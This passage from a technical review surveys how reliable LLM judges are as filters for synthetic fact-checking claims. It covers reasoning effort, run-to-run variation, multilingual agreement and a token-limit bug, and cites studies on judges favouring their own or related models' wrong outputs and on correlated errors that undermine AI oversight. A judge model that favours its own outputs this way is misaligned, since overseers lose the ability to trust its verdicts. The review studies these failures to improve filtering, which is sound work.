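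Other models gain little from reasoning. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high improved balanced accuracy from 73.8% to 74.1% and increased the cost by a fifth. However, their prompt asked for a bare label, and even at high effort the median answer used only 21 reasoning tokens, so the experiment hardly tested extended reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter checker that Seo and colleagues trained scored the same whether or not it wrote out its reasoning.

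The effect of reasoning also varied between models in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026). Four times as much reasoning did not raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the reference grades, while GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. According to *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), reasoning can even hurt when it leads the judge to irrelevant considerations. Testing a particular judge on a few hundred human-labelled claims would show whether reasoning helps it.

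Prompt wording can matter just as much. Tamber and colleagues tried two published prompts for judging whole summaries. Qwen2.5 72B scored 67.4% with one and 75.3% with the other, whereas GPT-4o's scores differed by less than a point. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), researchers found that Llama 3.3 often rejected claims with rounded numbers, so they changed the prompt to allow minor rounding. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and made the judge cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

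### Running the same judge twice

A judge's verdicts can change from one run to the next, as the scores did in Girrbach and colleagues' experiment. Much of this variation comes from *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate of verdict changes from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some variation remains at temperature 0, probably because of how providers run the models on their servers.

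A judge's verdict changes between runs mostly in close cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict every time for 40 pairs. For the other ten, two runs gave different verdicts about a third of the time.

Both of these experiments concerned judgements other than faithfulness. Faithfulness judgements may be steadier because the judge has a source to consult. Do Rosario and Atef ran Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability and no text, twice on their 495 claims, and its overall score changed by 0.8 points between runs. Its score on the RAGTruth portion changed from 79.0% to 92.7%. That portion contained only four unsupported claims, and most of the difference came from one verdict that changed.

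A developer could run the judge three times, at three times the price, and keep only the claims that pass every time. This would remove many of the borderline claims that a single run might pass by chance, but none of the errors that the judge makes consistently.

### What a large judge adds

Jev belongs to a new group of *decision models*, which answer fixed questions with probabilities. In November 2026 such models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, with scores from 78.5% to 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 79.51%, above the leader's 79.45%. The leaderboard weights each dataset equally, and AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims. A different verdict on one of those claims would therefore move a system's average by 0.08 points, which could reverse that order.

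A large general-purpose model, which Hobbs and Hinson don't name, did about as well, scoring 79.6% on a sample of 2,992 claims. Two cheap decision models scored 78.7% and 77.8% on the same sample. The labels may be part of the reason so many systems score only about 79%, since cleaning them raised most models' scores by ten points or more in Seo and colleagues' experiment.

Models with similar average scores can make different kinds of error. The next table is based on Do Rosario and Atef's 495 claims, and the share of supported claims that each model kept is calculated from their other figures. GPT-6 Astra was run at low reasoning effort.

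| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Supported claims kept | 82% | 73% |
| Unsupported claims passed | 23% | 14% |
| Purity of what passes | 84% | 89% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

Astra is the better gate if all that matters is the share of passed claims that are supported, but it discards more good claims than Jev. Much of the difference seems to come from Astra being stricter rather than better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, and a developer can make Jev stricter by raising its threshold. When Do Rosario and Atef considered only the 49% of claims on which Jev was most confident, 93.5% of those it labelled supported were correctly labelled. A generator can usually write more claims to replace those a strict gate discards.

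Requiring two cheap judges to be confident can make a filter even stricter. In Hobbs and Hinson's test of 29,320 claims, 78% of which were supported, both decision models were highly confident that 5,911 were supported, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct. Requiring this much confidence from both models would have kept only about a quarter of the supported claims, probably the easier ones.

Another way to save money is to send only the doubtful claims to the large judge. According to Do Rosario and Atef's calculations, this would match Astra's accuracy at a third of its cost. But sending the same share of claims at random did just as well, and the combination still passed 19% of unsupported claims. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had more success on general judging tasks, where its combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of the price.

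The large judge is easiest to justify when the source is long or the claim takes several steps to check. Li and colleagues found Jev within three points of GPT-6 where the verdict could be read off the text, but further behind in mathematics, code and logic. Hobbs and Hinson's full system, which includes the large model, beat its better decision model by 0.8 points on documents under 200 words and by 2.7 points on documents of 800 words or more. A small entailment model is a poor substitute on summaries that paraphrase heavily. Kumar and colleagues tested one that matched an LLM judge at finding errors in other source-based texts, with a quarter fewer false alarms, but its balanced accuracy on summaries was only 52%.

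Each claim in MultiSynFact is short and comes from a single source sentence, so a large judge would probably add little. At the prices in the table, judging all 3.8 million claims would cost at most about $34,000 with Astra and $184 with Jev. Part of the savings from using Jev would be enough to pay people to label a few thousand claims to set its threshold.

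## How reliability changes with language

Most of the evidence on judges so far comes from English, but MultiSynFact's second gate also screened 2.3 million Spanish and German claims. A filter may do worse outside English because it processes the language poorly, because it was trained on translated examples whose labels no longer fit, or because its instructions are in English while the claim is in another language. The remedies are, respectively, a stronger model, cleaner training data and a different prompt, but a low score alone doesn't show which one is needed. The score may also be low through no fault of the filter, because the generator writes worse text in that language or the human raters are stricter.

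### Few studies test the judge in every language

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* is based on a search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, as it stood in November 2025. The search found 650 papers that mention LLM judges. Only 49 also mentioned multilingual work or low-resource languages (those with little training data), and 33 of these used a language model to evaluate texts. Of those 33, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, two checked only whether its verdicts were consistent, and eight did neither.

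"At least one language" is a lenient criterion, because that language can be English. One team built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Of the eight papers without any check, one used GPT-4o to judge Nepali and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage. Another used a judge in 18 languages and treated its preferences as the correct labels.

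Some studies that compared LLM judges with people found problems. The two agreed less when the judges scored single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia. GPT-4 tended to give high scores where people disagreed with each other, especially in low-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. A filter with this leniency would let more bad items through in the languages where a developer is least likely to have a colleague who could spot them.

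### What a kappa of 0.3 measures

*How Reliable Is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) gave five judges the same content in 25 languages. According to Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, the mean Fleiss' kappa was about 0.3 and agreement was lower in low-resource languages. Neither multilingual training nor a larger model made the judges more consistent.

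This kappa measures how well a judge's scores agree across languages, not how well they agree with human scores. A judge that overrated every text by the same amount in all 25 languages would get a perfect kappa. Inconsistency is still a bad sign. If the German and Swahili translations of a text are equally good, a judge that gives the German a 5 and the Swahili a 3 must be wrong about at least one of them.

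The figure may also exaggerate the inconsistency. Fu and Liu scored human-written outputs that count as correct, so a competent judge should give nearly all of them high marks. Kappa is then subject to the same prevalence effect seen in the self-containedness ratings of Ullrich and colleagues. Mehrabi and colleagues adopted this design, and their kappa fell towards zero even though raw agreement was substantial.

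A study of safety judgements shows how large the effect can be. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated chatbot answers from English into five languages and asked each judge the same yes-or-no questions about every version. One question was whether the chatbot had refused to answer. The results for a single judge, Command-A, were:

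| Type of request | Raw agreement across languages | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in regulated fields and automated decisions | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Violence and other overt harms | 96.0% | 0.91 |

The chatbot almost never refused the first type of request, so a few inconsistent verdicts reduced alpha to zero. For a gate, the 99.9% is more useful because it measures how often the verdict stayed the same across languages. The verdict changed more often in other cases. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on whether the advice was safe had a raw agreement of only 80% and an alpha of 0.58.

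A kappa of 0.3 therefore isn't enough to determine how many claims would pass in one language and fail in another. But independent evidence supports the finding that judges do worse in low-resource languages. Mehrabi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which judges agreed less with people as the available data decreased.

### Why agreement was steady in M-GATE

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, seem to have found that LLM judges are about as reliable in languages with less digital support and training data as in those with more. They sorted languages into three tiers by these two criteria, and the correlation between LLM judges and human raters was 0.80 in the highest tier, 0.77 in the middle and 0.78 in the lowest.

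In one test, a model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, translates the result back. Three small judge models compare the original with the back-translated English and rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. Three professional linguists rated 300 of these pairs, each translated through one of 12 languages, including Tigrinya and Dzongkha. Neither the linguists nor the judge models saw the intermediate translation.

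The judges therefore read only English. Their steady agreement with people shows that the damage from translating a text into Dzongkha and back is as easy to recognise as the damage from doing the same with German. It does not show that a model can judge a Dzongkha text. Burkert and colleagues chose this design because they did not trust models to judge text directly in low-resource languages, citing Fu and Liu.

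| | Fu and Liu | Burkert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge reads | Texts in 25 languages | Two English texts |
| What its scores are compared with | Its own scores in other languages | The average score of three people |
| Quality of the texts | Human-written, correct | Equal numbers from each part of the scale |
| Judges | Five, tested separately | Average of GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
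| Result | Mean kappa of about 0.3 | Correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 |

The choice of texts widens the gap between the two results, because uniformly good texts lower kappa and an even spread from terrible to perfect tends to raise a correlation. The correlation would probably be lower in normal use, where most round trips score near the top of the scale and differ little, although Burkert and colleagues call their balanced sample the more stringent test. For 94 of the 100 source sentences, the judges' prompt also included a human-written statement of the meaning that the round trip had to preserve, which a reference-free filter normally doesn't get.

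A second M-GATE task does require models to read the language. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, half of them with a grammatical error, and kept only those that at least two of five test models misjudged. Three of the five models missed the error in a Finnish sentence that uses *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of *Thaimaahan*. On the hardest of these sentences, the best of 53 models reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of only 0.36 (like kappa, this is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers). Most models did little better than guessing, and they missed errors more often than they raised false alarms.

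The result is better than it sounds, because the linguists were paid to find sentences that fool models. On sentences not selected for difficulty, the coefficients were between 0.68 and 0.94. A current model used as a fluency filter would probably reject *puntalina*, a nonexistent Spanish word that Mistral generated, but accept subtler mistakes that a native speaker would notice.

Translating every claim into English before judging it, as M-GATE's results might suggest, would let the judge work in its best language, but translation can correct a claim's grammar and so hide the faults that a fluency filter is supposed to find. Translation is also least reliable for the languages that need it most. On a scale from 0 to 1, round-trip translation averaged 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. A filter would lose less because it would translate in only one direction, but translation errors would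 still make it reject some good claims.

### Faithfulness checkers in five languages

Direct tests of faithfulness checkers outside English show moderate losses. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, trained small models to check text against a source without any human labels. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model summarises a how-to article. It also writes a corrupted version of the article and summarises that.
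2. The pipeline splits both summaries into sentences and labels them faithful or unfaithful to the original article, depending on which summary they came from.
3. The model being trained judges each sentence and explains its verdict. If the verdict disagrees with the label, the model gets up to two more attempts.
4. The model then trains on the judgements that agreed with the labels, and the process repeats.

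The next table gives balanced accuracy (%) on human-labelled answers to questions, with Wikipedia articles as sources. The self-taught version of the small model was trained only on English.

| Checker | English | French | German | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6 | 63.5 | 57.9 | 57.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, self-taught | 77.8 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.1 | 66.1 | 71.5 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
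| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.6 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 81.0 |

The answers differ from language to language, so a higher score in Hindi than in English doesn't mean that a model is better at Hindi. Comparing two models on the same answers is safer. MiniCheck, whose training data is in English, is within a point of the much larger Qwen model in English but trails it by 4 to 10 points in the other languages. A developer who chose a checker from an English leaderboard would miss this difference.

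The small Qwen model's score in Hindi rose 24 points, from 57.5%, after training that contained no Hindi. It can hardly have learned Hindi from English summaries, so it must already have read the language well enough, and its low original score must have come mostly from a lack of skill at the task.

Training in the target language was often worse than training only in English. English-only training raised balanced accuracy by an average of 7.8 points across all the models and test languages, compared with 6.2 for a mixture of languages and 4.4 for Hindi alone. Including the test language in training tended to help only if the starting model scored above 65% in that language on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test. This makes sense because the model writes its own training examples, which will be poor in a language it handles badly.

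Alfano and colleagues machine-translated FRANK, a collection of labelled English summaries, into Italian, which allows a comparison between languages on the same items. Qwen2.5 72B scored 87.5% on the originals and 85.6% on the translations, and MiniCheck fell from 84.6% to 81.6%. These losses of two or three points reflect both translation errors and weaker reading of Italian, so the effect of weaker reading alone may be smaller. The team also planned a Hindi translation but dropped it after looking at the output and finding it poor.

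The NLI classifier in MultiSynFact's second gate degrades slightly more outside English than these checkers do. Its accuracy on XNLI is four to five points lower in Spanish and German than in English. XNLI is a poor guide for Hindi and Urdu because many of its labels no longer fit the translated text, so even a model that understood both languages perfectly would be marked wrong for disagreeing with those labels.

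### The language of the instructions

MultiSynFact's prompts were in English even when the claims were in Spanish or German. Whether instructions in the claim's language would have worked better depends on the judge. Mehrabi and colleagues compared nine ways of prompting four open models and collected more than a million scores from 1 to 5 for texts in 27 languages. The table shows how the average score changed when they translated the instructions into the text's language.

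| Language of the text | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Average of 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

These changes are large for a gate with a fixed threshold. The smaller Qwen model's Spanish scores fell by almost a full point, enough to lower a typical 4 to about 3.

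Gemma's gains probably have little to do with language. With the basic English prompt, Gemma scored human-written answers unusually low, at 2.29 out of 5 on question answering, but with the other prompts its scores were similar to those of the other judges. Several of those prompts were also in English, so almost any change of prompt seems to have helped.

Aya's losses are harder to explain. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions for only some languages, so the Yoruba prompt may have been badly translated. But they had checked the Persian prompt, and Aya's scores in Persian still fell by 1.19.

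A change in the average score doesn't show which prompt gives better judgements, so Mehrabi and colleagues compared the judges' scores with human ratings of 12,565 machine translations into 11 African languages. Compared with an English prompt that told the judge not to penalise text for being in another language, translating the instructions raised Gemma's correlation with the human ratings from 0.41 to 0.46 but lowered Aya's from 0.33 to 0.22. Aya's correlation rose to 0.40 with an English prompt that gave it the role of a professional translator.

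Even the best of these correlations leaves about four fifths of the variance in human scores unexplained. The published translation prompts also include a human reference translation, which a reference-free filter would not have. Choosing the right prompt matters, but none of these models would reliably filter African-language translations.

### Why fewer Hindi claims passed a human check

*Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* reports human ratings of claims by language, which *Beyond Translation*, a similar project, does not. A Qwen3 model wrote the claims in four languages from English-language OECD statistics. Every claim in the dataset had passed two LLM judges, Llama 3.3 70B and the same Qwen3 model. One native speaker per language then labelled a sample as good or bad.

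| Language | Claims in the sample | Rated good |
|---|---|---|
| English | 143 | 87% |
| Chinese | 66 | 91% |
| Spanish | 59 | 88% |
| Hindi | 49 | 66% |

Much of the gap between Hindi and the other languages comes from one phrase, "among OECD countries". For 13% of the Hindi sample, the annotator's only complaint was a minor issue with this phrase, which the researchers later decided was acceptable. Counting those claims as good raises the Hindi figure to 79%.

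No whole number of claims out of 49 rounds to 66% or 13%, but 31 and 6 out of 47 do, so two claims may have gone unrated. With 47 claims, the 95% confidence interval around 79% runs from about 65% to 88%, so the remaining gap to English could be due to chance.

The correction may also be too generous to Hindi. The researchers reconsidered one annotator's objection after seeing a low score, and a similar review might have raised the other languages' scores too. With only one annotator per language, nobody can separate the quality of the claims from the strictness of the annotator. Having two Hindi speakers rate the same 49 claims would have taken little work and resolved much of this uncertainty.

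The two judges seem to have rejected Hindi claims at about the same rate as Chinese and Spanish ones. The target number of generated claims was the same for every language other than English, and the final dataset has 10,632 in Hindi, 10,797 in Chinese and 10,174 in Spanish. If the Hindi claims really were worse, the filter failed to remove the additional bad ones.

### A language gap that came from a token limit

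A fault in the generator can look like a judge's weakness in a language. This happened in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026), which tested how well three LLM judges could tell a faithful answer from an unfaithful one in Turkish and English. The English pairs came from an existing benchmark. For the Turkish pairs, DeepSeek wrote both answers from Wikipedia passages. One of the judges, GLM, scored 0.96 in English and 0.64 in Turkish.

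Ballı tested the result in several ways before doubting it:

- The gap had first appeared with 50 items. With 500 it was still there, and the 95% confidence interval for the Turkish score was 0.60 to 0.68.
- GLM's technical reports described training data dominated by Chinese and English, which seemed to explain why its Turkish was weak.
- When Gemini wrote the Turkish answers instead of DeepSeek, GLM scored 1.00. Ballı concluded that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's answers in particular, and made this the central finding of the paper.

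Ballı then read 20 of the DeepSeek items and found no usable unfaithful answers. In the whole set, 81% of the answers meant to be unfaithful were the beginnings of polite openings such as *Tabii ki, iş...* ("Of course, her..."), 12% were identical to the supposedly faithful answer, and the rest were other fragments.

The cause was a limit on output length. Ballı had set it to five tokens because the judges had to output only one letter, and the code that called DeepSeek to write answers used the same setting. Gemini's separate code had no such limit. With the limit raised to 300 tokens, 98.8% of DeepSeek's answers were valid and GLM scored 1.00.

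The larger sample could not reveal the fault because every new item had it too. Adding items reduced only random error, which made a wrong conclusion look more precise. The switch to Gemini changed both the model and the code that called it, and Ballı credited the model. Ballı had noticed a direct clue, that DeepSeek's answers averaged two words and Gemini's about 45, but took it to mean that very short answers reveal which judge has the weakest Turkish.

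The size of the drop is uncertain because the 0.64 may measure consistency rather than accuracy. Ballı calls the measure "selection accuracy", but the methods section defines selection as how often a judge makes the same choice when the options are labelled A and B as when they are labelled 1 and 2. Measuring consistency could explain why Gemini scored 0.99 on the same broken pairs, since a judge that always picks the first option is perfectly consistent.

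Ballı now recommends three steps before anyone computes a statistic, repeated for every combination of generator, language and prompt:

1. Read 15 to 20 raw items in full.
2. Report the average length of the generated texts.
3. Report how many texts are copies of the correct answer, and how many are fragments or begin with a conversational opening.

If about 10% or more of the items are defective, the developer should repair or exclude that combination. The number to read follows from a simple formula. To have a probability *C* of seeing at least one bad item when a share *p* of them are bad, a person must read at least

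n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

A 99% chance of finding at least one bad item requires a random sample of 13 items if 30% are bad and 44 if 10% are bad. If 5% are bad, a random sample of 20 will contain no bad items 36% of the time.

MultiSynFact has three languages and three labels, so 20 claims from each combination would make a sample of 180, which people who read the languages could check in a few hours. The NLI gate would be a poor substitute for this check. A fragment such as "Of course, her..." neither follows from a source nor contradicts it, so the model might well classify it as neutral and keep it as a not-info claim.

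Ballı argues that no mechanical check can reliably detect a faulty item when a model has written the wrong answer freely. Errors made by rule are easier to verify. In one test, a program that was supposed to change a number in each of 50 Turkish sentences deliberately left 20 unchanged, and a comparison with the originals caught all 20. The argument is too pessimistic about truncation. Most providers return a flag when a model stops at its token limit, so a pipeline that discarded every flagged text would have caught the truncation without a Turkish reader.

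## Filters that share the generator's errors

A filter that is right 90% of the time is of little use if the other 10% are the items that the generator got wrong. This overlap is most likely when the same model generates and filters the text, as Mistral did in MultiSynFact's first gate. Using two different models reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### Why a metric is also a generator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that every reference-free metric is in effect another text generator, with a generator's limits. The argument has four steps:

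1. A generator gives each possible output *y* for an input *x* a score θ(*x*, *y*), then searches for the output with the highest score, f(*x*) = argmax over *y* of θ(*x*, *y*).
2. A reference-based metric M(*x*, *y*, *y\**) also depends on a human reference *y\**. A reference-free metric M(*x*, *y*) depends only on the input and output, just like the generator's score.
3. A developer could therefore generate text with the metric, by searching for g(*x*) = argmax over *y* of M(*x*, *y*).
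4. By definition, no output can beat g(*x*) on that metric. The metric therefore favours systems whose outputs resemble g(*x*) and penalises departures from it, including improvements.

The metric Prism-src can score its own mistranslation above a correct human translation. Prism-src is a translation model that scores a translation by the average log-probability it assigns to the tokens. Deutsch and colleagues had it translate a German sentence about a man who isn't ill but has *einen mächtigen Kater*. *Kater* means both "hangover" and "cat". The human translator wrote that he "only has quite a hangover", while Prism-src wrote that he "has only one powerful cat". Prism-src scored its own translation at −0.4 and the human one at −1.6, which correspond to average probabilities of about 67% and 20% per token. A filter with a threshold of −1 would keep the mistranslation and discard the correct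 translation.

Searching for the best output is harder with COMET-QE, which only scores finished translations. Deutsch and colleagues had a strong translation system produce several candidates for each sentence and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. From German to English, the chosen translations averaged 0.478 on COMET-QE, compared with 0.347 for the best system in a 2019 competition. But across their experiments, translations chosen this way often scored average or worse on metrics that use references. No human rated them, so their true quality is uncertain.

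Human translations often scored badly. Only one German-English system had a lower Prism-src score than the human references. COMET-QE showed less of this bias, possibly because its developers trained it on human ratings, including ratings of human translations.

To test the fourth step, Deutsch and colleagues treated the outputs each metric scored highest as references and measured how closely other systems' outputs resembled them. This resemblance correlated at 0.95 with Prism-src's scores and 0.92 with COMET-QE's. However, a fair metric would also produce a high correlation, because good translations tend to resemble one another. They cite a 2021 study by Sweta Agrawal and others, which found no sign that resembling Prism-src's own output raised a system's rank above the one human raters gave it.

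### From ranking systems to discarding items

Deutsch and colleagues object to using reference-free metrics to measure progress, but they accept that fluency and faithfulness have to be assessed without references. They also approve of using quality estimation to flag translations that may need correction, which is closer to what a quality gate does than ranking is.

The argument also proves less about gates than it seems to. Any function that scores a pair of texts has a highest-scoring output for a given source, even if the function would make a terrible generator. For an NLI model, that output may be little more than a copy of the source. This is harmless in a gate that only has to keep unsupported claims below a threshold. It becomes a problem when the pipeline selects for high scores, for instance by generating twenty versions of a claim and keeping the highest-scoring one, as Deutsch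 and colleagues did with COMET-QE.

Shared errors are a problem in every gate, while the low scores of human translations matter only when human-written text goes through the same gate. For example, a filter that misinterprets *Kater* as "cat" will pass the mistranslation "powerful cat" even if the developer filters only lightly.

### Is checking easier than generating?

Letting a model check its own work makes sense if checking is easier than generating. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* with 11 models on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Each model answered the questions and then compared its own answers with those of other models. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately on pairs with exactly one correct answer, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90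 in programming.

Qwen2.5-72B's results show why a good average can mislead. When the model preferred its own mathematics answer in such a pair, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

Faithfulness should be easier to check than mathematics because the evidence is in the prompt. A judge can detect an invented date by looking for it in the source, even if the same model generated the date. Having the source doesn't help in this way when the generator misread it, since the same model will probably misread it again when judging.

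### How much self-preference is bias?

Choosing one's own wrong answer 86% of the time looks like favouritism, but a judge may simply be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer:

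self-preference = p(vote for own wrong answer) − p(vote for another model's wrong answer).

On mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% and other models' wrong answers 34%, so only the 20-point difference counts as self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability 5 points lower than other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the apparent self-preference across 37,448 comparisons to uncertainty.

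Such averages hide differences between models. The average reduction in mathematics was 99%, partly because several models favoured other models' wrong answers over their own, which offset the self-preference that remained in the larger Qwen models. The mathematics figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 questions, but the model also kept a 19-point self-preference on a test of general knowledge.

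Other studies that control for quality disagree about how much bias remains. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes subtracting a trusted judgement from the score a judge gives its own text, so that good work doesn't count as bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a gap among ten judges disappeared after the analysis accounted for quality and for two judges that overrated nearly everything.

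Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested something much closer to a gate. Judges gave a pass or fail on single criteria, such as whether a text avoided commas or whether code passed a given test, and programs supplied the correct verdicts. The measure was

ratio = share of the judge's own failures that it passed / share of unrelated models' failures that it passed.

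On code, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for Gemma 3 12B. On instructions such as "no commas", the 12 judges' ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and most were statistically indistinguishable from 1.

The figure of 20 should be read cautiously because GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97% accurate, so it must have passed very few of the other models' failures. The formula also doesn't adjust for test difficulty, and GPT-5 probably fails mainly on hard tests, while weaker models fail easy ones too. Pombal and colleagues report that some self-preference remains when they control for difficulty.

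Bad items reduce a dataset's purity equally whether the judge is biased towards them or cannot tell that they are bad, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is mostly uncertainty, another judge of the same ability will pass many of the same items, so the developer needs a more capable judge or better evidence in the prompt.

### Judges from the same family

A developer who wants to avoid self-grading may still choose another model from the same company. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers from all four in 9,312 trials. No judge saw its own answers. The table shows the average support for each family's answers, where 1 is a win and 0.5 a tie. The third column is calculated from the second, since each judge's support averages 0.5.

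| Family | Support from its own family's judge | That judge's support for other families | Support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

The fair comparison is between the second and fourth columns, which concern the same answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is misleading, because all the judges tended to give Qwen's answers more support and Yi's less. This makes the Qwen judge seem heavily biased and the Yi judge seem perfectly fair. Every family got extra support from its own judge, between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points, with an average of 6.7. The effect did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgements of quality, although their two annotators agreed only moderately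 (a kappa of 0.48).

Much of the family effect is associated with how predictable the text is to the judge. Judges gave tokens an average probability of about 50% in same-family text, compared with 25% in other text. Accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Prism-src scored the cat higher for a similar reason, because it measures only predictability.

Swapping the order of the two answers also changed these judges' verdict in 55% of comparisons, so family preference was a fairly small bias in very noisy judgments.

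### When the student resembles the judge

A judge can also favour a model trained on the output of models related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the small models against one another.

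The leakage score measures how much a student's win rate rises when its own teacher is the judge. If a student wins 60% of comparisons according to its teacher and 40% according to the other judge, the average is 50%, and the teacher's figure is 10 points, or 20%, above it. The score averages this percentage over the two students in a pair. The next table gives the scores for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

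| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The same test with GPT-4o and Llama as teachers gave −0.1%, so the table is a poor guide to how much leakage to expect for other pairs.

The judges performed close to chance when asked to identify their own students' answers, so they probably weren't recognising them. Style seems to explain part of the leakage between GPT and Gemini, which fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits.

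Preference leakage is mainly a danger when a developer evaluates a dataset's quality. If one company's models write the data, filter it and grade the model trained on it, the final grade may rise because the trained model has picked up the generator's style. MultiSynFact raises a related problem by using mDeBERTa as both the filter and the trained model, although it scored the trained model against fixed labels rather than with a judge.

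### Different companies, similar mistakes

Using a judge from another company removes self-preference and most family preference, but the judge and the generator may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

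Having the same developer raised this agreement by only 2 to 7 points, so most of it remains between models from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar errors. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark answers as right or wrong without a reference. Across 39 models, judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

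Switching to a different kind of filter is a more promising remedy than switching to another language model. A program that compares numbers doesn't depend on a language model's interpretation of a sentence, and COMET-QE's milder bias suggests that training on human ratings helps. An NLI model has weaknesses too, such as relying too much on word overlap, but they may differ from the generator's. MultiSynFact's two filters, Mistral and an NLI model, often disagreed, but that doesn't show whether their errors overlap. Finding out would require labeling a sample of claims and counting the bad ones that pass both filters.

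Asking the judge to reason first is a less dependable remedy. It reduced harmful self-preference in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, including increases for some Qwen models.

### What a panel adds

Panels of judges are a popular remedy. In 2024, Verga and colleagues found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of models from five families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained.

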